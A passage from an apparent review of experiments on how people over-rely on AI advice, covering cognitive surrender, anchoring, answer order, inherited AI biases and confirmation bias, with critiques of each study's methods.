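A chatbot can answer a whole question and give its reasons, so a user can adopt its answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined part of a task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading is using a calculator for arithmetic (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the AI's output supports the user's judgement or replaces it. For example, a manager is offloading when she asks a chatbot to add up three suppliers' quotes, but surrendering when she asks it which supplier to choose and places the order without reading its reasons.

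Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to specific errors, whereas surrender is a broader dependence on AI for one's judgements. Someone who copies a correct answer without reading it has surrendered, but this is not automation bias as described in the previous section, which requires available evidence that the automation was wrong. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be rational, since people may do best to defer to a system that performs better than they do. Researchers cannot tell from an answer alone whether someone surrendered, because that depends on how the person reached it.

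### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

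In Study 1, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 people worked alone, and 238 had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short explanation. Participants could consult the assistant as much as they liked or ignore it, and typed in their own final answers.

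People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the assistant available, participants solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles on which they opened the chat. Participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where the assistant was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong.

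Participants with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some increase was justified, since the assistant was right about half the time and helped them solve about 51% of the puzzles overall, some 5 points more than people working alone. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and it was not significantly lower among participants whose assistant was wrong more often.

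### Errors people would have made anyway

The assistant's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, which many people give without help. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that 455 people gave the intuitive wrong answer to 55% of such questions. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), 41.1% of people's answers on a similar test were intuitive errors and 22.8% were other errors. A participant who thinks "10 cents", asks the assistant and reads "10 cents" has followed wrong advice, but the advice did not cause the mistake.

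The results of Study 1 allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes the assistant's wrong answers caused. Participants got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong without AI and 68.5% wrong when the assistant was wrong, a difference of about 14 per 100 puzzles. They opened the chat on 53 of every 100 puzzles. If the assistant made no difference on the rest, its errors caused about 27 additional mistakes per 100 consultations. Participants followed the wrong answer in 80 of every 100 consultations, but in most of the 80 they would probably have been wrong without help. The 27 additional mistakes are still a large loss, since people working alone would have solved only about 46 of 100 puzzles.

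Shaw and Nave measure surrender by outcome, which may overstate how common it was. Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. In 19.7% of cases they rejected the answer and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% they rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

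These measures do not match the definitions. A participant who thought hard, settled on 10 cents and then read the same figure in the chat counts as having surrendered, and one who rejected the assistant's answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, despite handing nothing over to the assistant. Asking participants for an answer before they opened the chat, as Schemmer and colleagues do, would have shown who changed their minds. The 73.2% is better read as the rate at which people ended up with the assistant's wrong answer after consulting it.

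### A time limit, pay and feedback

Studies 2 and 3 tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, changes how people use the assistant. Each participant could consult it on six of the seven puzzles and solved the seventh without it, as a baseline. In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

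The table gives the percentage of puzzles that participants solved. For Study 2, the two columns with AI cover only the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice.

| Condition | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2: 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3: no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3: pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

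In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from all participants, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with a correct assistant. People with a correct assistant did better under pressure mainly because they also did better without the time limit. Shaw and Nave describe a correct assistant as a buffer against time pressure, and the people who used it regularly lost fewer points to the time limit than people without AI.

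The time limit hardly affected how often people followed wrong answers (74.6% without it and 72.3% with it), but it made people who rejected a wrong answer less likely to solve the puzzle. In the pooled data, people with the time limit rejected the assistant's answer and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of the consultations where the assistant was wrong, about 12 points less than without the limit. They rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8%, about 8 points more than without the limit. People in a hurry may doubt an answer but not have time to find a better one.

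Pay and feedback had a larger effect on how people used the assistant. With both, participants who consulted it rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). This is evidence that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

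Pay and feedback also raised accuracy by about 22 points when people solved puzzles without AI, compared with about 15 points when the AI was wrong. Among people who got pay and feedback, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, while in the control group it lowered accuracy by about 12. That difference could easily be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without AI. But there is no sign in the experiment that pay and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice relative to what people could do on their own. They may have helped mostly by making people try harder on all the puzzles.

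Study 3 gave the same participants both pay and feedback, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. This limits what it shows about risk awareness, because the pay gave participants a reason to check even if the feedback did not make them more aware that the assistant makes mistakes. They could learn fairly little from the feedback, since someone who opened the chat on half of six puzzles would have seen only three of its answers. Shaw and Nave recommend education in digital literacy and signals of the AI's uncertainty, but their experiments tested neither.

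Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to reject it and solve the puzzle. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, which weakens the evidence for the link with trust, as it did in Skitka's study.

### Is a third system of thought needed?

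Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI outside the brain. It is automated, draws its answers from data and responds to the user. They describe several routes to an answer. In offloading, the user consults System 3 and uses its output in their own deliberation. In surrender, the user accepts the AI's answer without deliberating, after at most a brief intuitive reaction. In what they call autopilot, the question goes straight to the AI and its answer comes straight back. People can also combine the routes, for example by checking an answer before adopting it.

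Chiriatti and colleagues propose a different extension, calling AI "System 0". *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) connects their idea with theories of extended cognition, in which tools can form part of a person's thinking. Both proposals draw attention to people's ability to get answers from outside sources, which older theories of reasoning often left out.

However, the experimental results can be explained without a third system. Accuracy rose when the assistant was right and fell when it was wrong, which would happen with any adviser people sometimes follow, such as a classmate. Unlike Systems 1 and 2, which are ways a person thinks, System 3 is a source of answers. The user still decides whether to accept those answers, and accepting one quickly looks like ordinary System 1 thinking.

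Shaw and Nave offer Study 3 as a way to distinguish surrender from a simple habit of deferring to AI. They argue that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, feedback about its errors should weaken the deference. It did weaken, with the proportion of wrong answers that participants followed falling from 80.0% to 57.7%, and the rest may have persisted because participants saw so few errors. A stronger test would give people the same wrong answer from an AI, a human and a printed answer sheet. If they scrutinised the AI's answer less even when they considered the three sources equally reliable, that would show something specific to AI, though it still might not justify proposing a new cognitive system.

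Even the two older systems are in dispute. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that one prominent version of the two-system approach has problems of parsimony and falsifiability, and that researchers must test how far a process has the features of either system. A third system needs the same testing. For now, "cognitive surrender" is a useful name for accepting an AI's answer without scrutiny, even for people who don't accept the theory. This behavior overlaps heavily with weak automation bias.

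### Giving up on "I don't know"

In the puzzle experiments, a user could only be right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI also makes people less willing to decline to answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer incorrectly.

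In Study 1a, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. Because the AI failed to respond to about 10% of requests, the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The figures were then 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 repeated these rules beside every question. Study 4 did the same and displayed the AI's answer automatically.

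| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2: stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3: stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: no stakes, AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4: stakes, AI shown automatically | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

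The most important result is the fall in accuracy, which in the conditions without stakes went from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Participants must have given up many answers that would have been right, because if they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, its wrong answers would have replaced only "I don't know". Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When there were no stakes, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, which suggests that people believed the AI's answers and were not just passing them on.

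Study 4 shows that people can be affected by advice they did not ask for. In the earlier experiments, people who chose to consult the AI might already have decided to give an answer. In Study 4, the advice was on the screen from the start, and "I don't know" answers still almost disappeared. Search engines present advice in the same way when they put an AI summary above their results.

Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI less (4.93 times instead of 5.44 out of six in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3) and got more answers right. Before each experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues had registered a prediction that financial stakes would make people more willing to decline to answer, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed this weakening. Stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" by 4, 9 and 5 points without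 AI, and by less than 1, 6 and 6 points with it. The effects of AI and money were largely separate, and AI's was much larger.

The sums were small, but so was the basic payment of 30 pence. Under the rules of Study 2, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, enough to cancel out most or all of the basic payment, compared with about 8 cents for one without AI. Larger stakes might still have more effect, particularly outside an experiment, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their job.

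### Unusual errors and reasonable trust

All these experiments showed participants far more AI errors than people normally see. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* includes a comparison of answers to trick questions in which ChatGPT-4 never gave the intuitive wrong answer, and Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to give it. Marcoccia and colleagues chose both their questions and their model so that the AI would fail. When they also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong, about the vehicle a character drives, but answered most of the others correctly.

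Whether access to AI helps depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. With the accuracy rates from Study 1, people would do worse with the assistant than alone only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. If it was wrong on 10%, they would solve about 67%, compared with 45.8% alone. Both estimates assume that people would keep using it in the same way. In a more ordinary comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that its standard chatbot reduced people's errors on seven tasks with known answers by about 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them more certain by about 0.16 standard deviations, which is less worrying given that their accuracy improved.

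As in the mammogram experiment, frequent errors may have made participants suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily people follow a wrong answer when errors are rare. They are poor evidence of how often AI misleads people in everyday life, but better evidence of how people tend to respond when it is wrong.

A related objection is that participants were behaving sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI cannot have been sensible delegation because its answers were usually wrong, but participants did not know this. Although they overrelied on the AI judged by the outcome, whether their strategy was sensible depends on what they had reason to expect. Someone who has found chatbots good at factual questions might reasonably expect the same for questions about films. The objection is weaker for participants who clearly remembered the film and still adopted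 the AI's answer, but the experiments did not record what each person remembered before seeing the advice.

Participants are easier to fault on the puzzles in one respect, because anyone can check "10 cents" by adding up the prices. But a wrong answer carried no penalty in Study 1, so even a quick check may not have seemed worth the effort. In Study 3, participants had a reason to check, and they rejected twice as many wrong answers. At least some of the surrender was therefore a response to having little at stake. The remaining errors could reflect misplaced trust, failed checks or puzzles that people found too hard, and each would call for a different remedy.

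Both sets of experiments are reported in preprints. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, lists none for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, and no independent group appears to have published a direct replication. Marcoccia and colleagues support part of its findings with a different task, in which people again became less accurate and more confident when they could consult an AI that was wrong. So there is fairly good evidence that people follow wrong answers to short questions in online or laboratory experiments, but much less evidence about decisions in which people have strong views of their own.

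In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion, and then made a choice with real money. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may be more willing to accept an AI's answer to a factual question than its advice on what to do with their money.

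Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving parts of a diagram. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In a separate placement test, response times on word problems also fell when students were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems.

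The researchers call this a population-level sign of cognitive surrender. The pattern points to AI use, although they inferred this from response times rather than observing it. But cognitive surrender means taking the AI's answer as one's own judgement. A student who pastes in a homework problem to finish sooner may know that they haven't understood it. Such a student has chosen to skip the work, and a warning that AI can be wrong would give them little reason to do it.

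## Anchoring on the AI's answer and learning its errors

A user who examines the evidence can still end up too close to the AI's answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the general effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). When people estimate a number by adjusting from a starting value, they tend to adjust too little. In one demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

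This pull of a first value on the judgement that follows is called anchoring. Unlike someone showing automation bias, an anchored person still deliberates. Suppose a surveyor would price a roof repair at £4,000 without help, and an AI estimates £7,000. If she copies £7,000 into her report without working out the cost, she shows automation bias. If she starts from £7,000, inspects the roof and takes off only £1,000 because the timber is sound, she is anchored. Her £6,000 estimate lies between her unaided figure and the AI's. A yes-or-no question has no intermediate answer, so someone who adjusts too little agrees with the AI, and an observer cannot tell the two biases apart.

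For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far people shift towards the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure, the weight of advice, among the standard ones:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The surveyor gave the AI's estimate a weight of 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. Moving towards an accurate adviser is correct, so this weight does not prove a bias. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its average squared error. A surveyor who is as accurate as the AI should settle on £5,500. If her typical error is twice the AI's, she should give the AI a weight of 0.8 and settle on £6,400, so at £6,000 she relies on it too little. If the AI's typical error is twice hers, she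 should settle on £4,600, so her final estimate is £1,400 too high.

The wheel of fortune avoids this problem because its number carries no information, so any shift toward it is a mistake. An AI's answer is usually informative, so experiments on anchoring to AI need other controls.

### Giving people more time

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' theorem. A person choosing between two answers combines the evidence, the AI's prediction and their prior belief, each expressed as a ratio favouring one answer over the other:

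odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

For a rational person, all three powers equal 1. For an anchored person, β, the power on the AI's prediction, is above 1. Suppose a student's record makes failing three times as likely as passing, and an AI that is right two times in three predicts a pass. With no prior leaning, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 2, or 2/3, so a rational person predicts a fail. If β is 2, the AI's factor of 2 is squared, so the odds become 1/3 × 4, or 4/3, and the person agrees with the AI and predicts a pass.

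In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw an AI's prediction for each case and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. The researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

Participants had good reason to trust the AI. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had chosen practice cases that matched this figure, but it was right in only 58% of the test cases. At 85% accuracy, the odds favour the AI's answer by nearly 6 to 1, so in the example above a rational person who believed the figure would also predict a pass. When participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions, this therefore reflected both anchoring and reasonable trust in a false figure. The comparison between time limits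 is more informative, since each participant worked under all four. Even so, someone who cannot consider ten facts about a student in 10 seconds may be sensible to rely on the AI. Rastogi and colleagues draw on a theory that treats insufficient adjustment as a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to give people more time on cases where the AI has low confidence. Two groups had 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 seconds for each of the rest, and one group also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The last column of the table covers only the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong.

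| Group | Time on low-confidence cases | Correct: all cases | Correct: AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time based on confidence | 25 seconds | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time based on confidence, confidence shown | 25 seconds | 61.9% | 43.8% |

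People without AI had the same 25 seconds and the same facts as the last two groups, so lack of time cannot explain why those groups did so much worse when the AI was wrong. Extra time alone made almost no difference. The group that also saw the AI's confidence did better when the AI was wrong. But no group saw the confidence without the change in timing, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

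### Who answers first

Another way to separate anchoring from sensible updating is to vary when people see the AI's answer. Someone who weighs the evidence properly should reach the same conclusion whether they see it before or after forming their own. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it. The AI's answers showed a confidence score for every finding, with a red flag if the score was 60% or more.

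Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. With so few participants, this difference is only weak evidence (p = 0.07). The effect of the flag is a better test. A finding that scores 59%, just below the threshold for a flag, is almost as likely to be real as one that scores 60%, so there is little reason to treat them very differently. But the flag raised the chance of reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI first, compared with 11 among the others. Some of this jump may be reasonable, because the instructions warned that the scores might not be true probabilities and the flag showed which ones counted as positive. But that applies to both groups, so it does not explain why the flag had about twice the effect on those who saw the AI first.

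The order made little difference for flagged findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%) but a larger difference for the rest (76% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings.

Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 90% for those who answered first, while the AI alone scored 94%. But on findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Answering first did not appear to take longer, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a substantial difference.

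People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may anchor on their own instead. The eight radiologists who committed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI. They would probably have done better to change more. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was right on about 4% more findings than they were. Since each finding is either present or absent, one side was right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that it was the AI in roughly two-thirds of them. The study judged correctness by a majority vote among at least ten other radiologists, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are open to dispute. The radiologists who committed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

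Earlier experiments with laypeople, which Fogliato and colleagues summarise, gave mixed results. Green and Chen found that people predicted slightly better when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found that they relied less on wrong advice. Another experiment by Fogliato detected no effect of order on anchoring or performance.

In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. If committing to an answer makes people hold on to it, those studies underestimate how strongly AI influences people who see its answer first, as many chatbot users do.

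### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

An AI can also change judgements that people make later without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest the rule was reversed. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but always mislabelled the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.59).

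In the second experiment, with 199 people, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 samples. In the third, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
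| Experiment 2: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. Having first done the task correctly on their own did not protect people from these mistakes once the AI was introduced. People also carried the AI's error over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, those who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.15 for those who had not (d = 0.37).

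Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people made after the AI was switched off, when they had no displayed answer to anchor on. Participants may have been slow to return to careful examination, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. In Experiment 3, people whose AI had been switched off misclassified 33% of the samples with 40% dark cells but only about 1% of those with 60%. The majority makes up 60% of the cells in both kinds of sample, so people who were merely careless should have made mistakes on both.

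These errors are hard to defend as a reasonable response to the AI's advice. Participants knew the rule and had passed a practice test on it, people without the AI made few mistakes, and 81% of participants in Experiment 3 said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Some may still have concluded that they had misunderstood the rule. The experiments also didn't test whether a mistaken human adviser would have had the same effect.

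*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test warnings, and the effect reappeared. In one experiment, participants who received no warning misclassified 29% of the affected samples with the AI and 19% afterwards. In another, they misclassified about 30% and 28%.

### From people to AI and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared AI with human advisers. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

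The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards sad, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in the faces predicts the label, always guessing the more common label gives the highest accuracy.

Four new groups of 50 people then did the task. On each trial they gave an answer, saw an adviser's answer and could change their own. The advice came from the network or from people, and the researchers described it either truthfully or as coming from the other source. The table shows how much participants' initial answers, given before they saw the advice for that set of faces, shifted towards "more sad".

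| Source of the advice | Label | Shift from baseline, in points | Changed answer when adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| Human | Human | 0.9 (within chance) | 11% |

When the AI was correctly labelled as an AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, and the overall shift was large (d = 0.84). Participants answered before seeing the advice, so they had learned to judge new faces differently rather than copying the advice or anchoring on it.

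The human advisers were much less biased than the AI, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time, so the gap between the first and last rows does not show that people learn more readily from AI. The swapped labels are a better test. The label had a large effect on whether people changed an answer after seeing the advice, but a less certain effect on the learned bias, where its influence became apparent only over time. Much of the AI's greater effect therefore came from its stronger and more consistent bias.

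Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop in which small errors can snowball. Their experiment went from people to an AI and back to people. They did not train a second AI on the newly biased answers, so the idea that the bias would keep growing is an untested prediction.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went right. They worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one that overestimated by about 25 points, and a noisy one whose errors were as large on average but had no consistent direction. Participants overestimated by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 points at baseline (d = 0.28) and 1.2 with the noisy one. The result with the noisy algorithm shows that large errors alone do not produce the bias. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, their bias reached 5.0 points (d = 0.72).

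Glickman and Sharot accept that such learning may be perfectly rational if people believe the AI is better at the task than they are. Participants saw the algorithm's answers but not the correct ones. If the algorithm's answers kept showing more rightward movement than they saw, they had some reason to doubt their own eyesight, even though their judgements of the dots became biased as a result. When the algorithm was accurate, the same kind of learning reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

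However, participants do not seem to have adjusted deliberately. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large. To find out whether they learned too much from the biased algorithm, researchers would have to tell people how accurate each adviser was and compare how far their answers shifted with how far they should have shifted given that accuracy.

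A third experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces before and after seeing these pictures, and the share of picks that were white men rose from 32% to 38%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. In all these studies, participants made their later judgements in the same session, so it is unclear whether the effects last for days or weeks.

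## Confirmation bias and AI that agrees with the user

People often have a view before they consult an AI. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek information that fits what one already believes, and to give it more weight. Suppose a shop manager thinks sales fell because of bad weather. She may accept an AI's report after a glance if it gives the same explanation, but go through it line by line looking for faults if it attributes the fall to her prices. She will then rely too much on the AI when it makes the same mistakes she does, and too little when it could correct them. A general warning that AI makes errors might even give her an excuse to dismiss the reports she dislikes.

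Some resistance to unwelcome advice is reasonable. Suppose the manager is 60% sure that the weather was the main cause (odds of 1.5 to 1), and the AI is right 80% of the time on such questions. Its agreement should multiply her odds by 4, making her 86% sure, and its disagreement should divide them by 4, leaving her 27% sure. These figures already take her initial belief into account, so she shows confirmation bias if she also treats the AI as 90% accurate when it agrees with her and 60% accurate when it doesn't. Counting her belief twice in this way would leave her 93% sure after agreement and 50% sure after disagreement.

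The ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised measure only part of confirmation bias, because they leave out cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake, even if the AI's agreement stopped the user from checking.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

The manager knew how accurate her AI was, but many users don't. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether such users judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Participants recruited online used 22 facts, such as ages and a rating of the date's attractiveness, to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In each case they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

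On each of the first 20 of the 30 cases, people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80% had given the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. This let the researchers create models that agreed with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. They then measured how willing participants were to follow the model on the last ten cases, which were the same for everyone.

Participants who knew nothing about the model's performance relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, participants learned before the last ten cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20. Their reliance then depended mostly on this accuracy figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about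 reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed.

How often a model agrees with a user can indicate its accuracy if the user is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. For example, someone who is right on 90% of the cases they feel sure about will agree with a 90% accurate model on 82% of those cases, and with a 60% accurate model on only 58%. But a poor model that makes the same mistakes as the user will also agree with them often and seem reliable. Lu and Yin therefore warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on models that share them and too little on models that would compensate for them.

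Later evidence suggests that agreement matters mainly when people have little other information. In one experiment, people were more confident in their predictions when an AI tool agreed with them more often, but only if they got no feedback on outcomes. Homophily, the preference for sources similar to oneself, had only a limited influence in the same experiment.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

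A prior belief may also be a stereotype about a group of people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. This differs from automation bias, which would lead an official to follow an algorithm despite contrary evidence, whoever the case concerned. An official could reject most of the algorithm's advice and still show selective adherence by following it more for some groups than for others.

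In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. However, this comparison can only detect greater deference to algorithms than to experts, so it would not show whether people deferred too much to both.

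The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and it gave the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened with both sources of advice, so the bias seems to lie in how people use advice in general. An algorithm that treated every group fairly could still contribute to unfair decisions if officials acted on its negative predictions more often for one group.

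A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness of a specific risk can change behaviour. But the experiment had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard of the scandal, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

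### An AI that overpredicts a rare disease

An AI's bias can combine with a user's beliefs about how common something is (its base rate). Von Felten and colleagues studied this with base rate neglect, the tendency to give base rates too little weight. Forty-six people in the UK judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that did not clearly point to any one disease. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

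Each participant judged 60 patients with help from each of two AIs, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. One AI was trained on equal numbers of dengue, cold and influenza cases. The other was trained on about nine times as many dengue cases as cold and influenza cases combined, so it predicted dengue too often. The researchers selected cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

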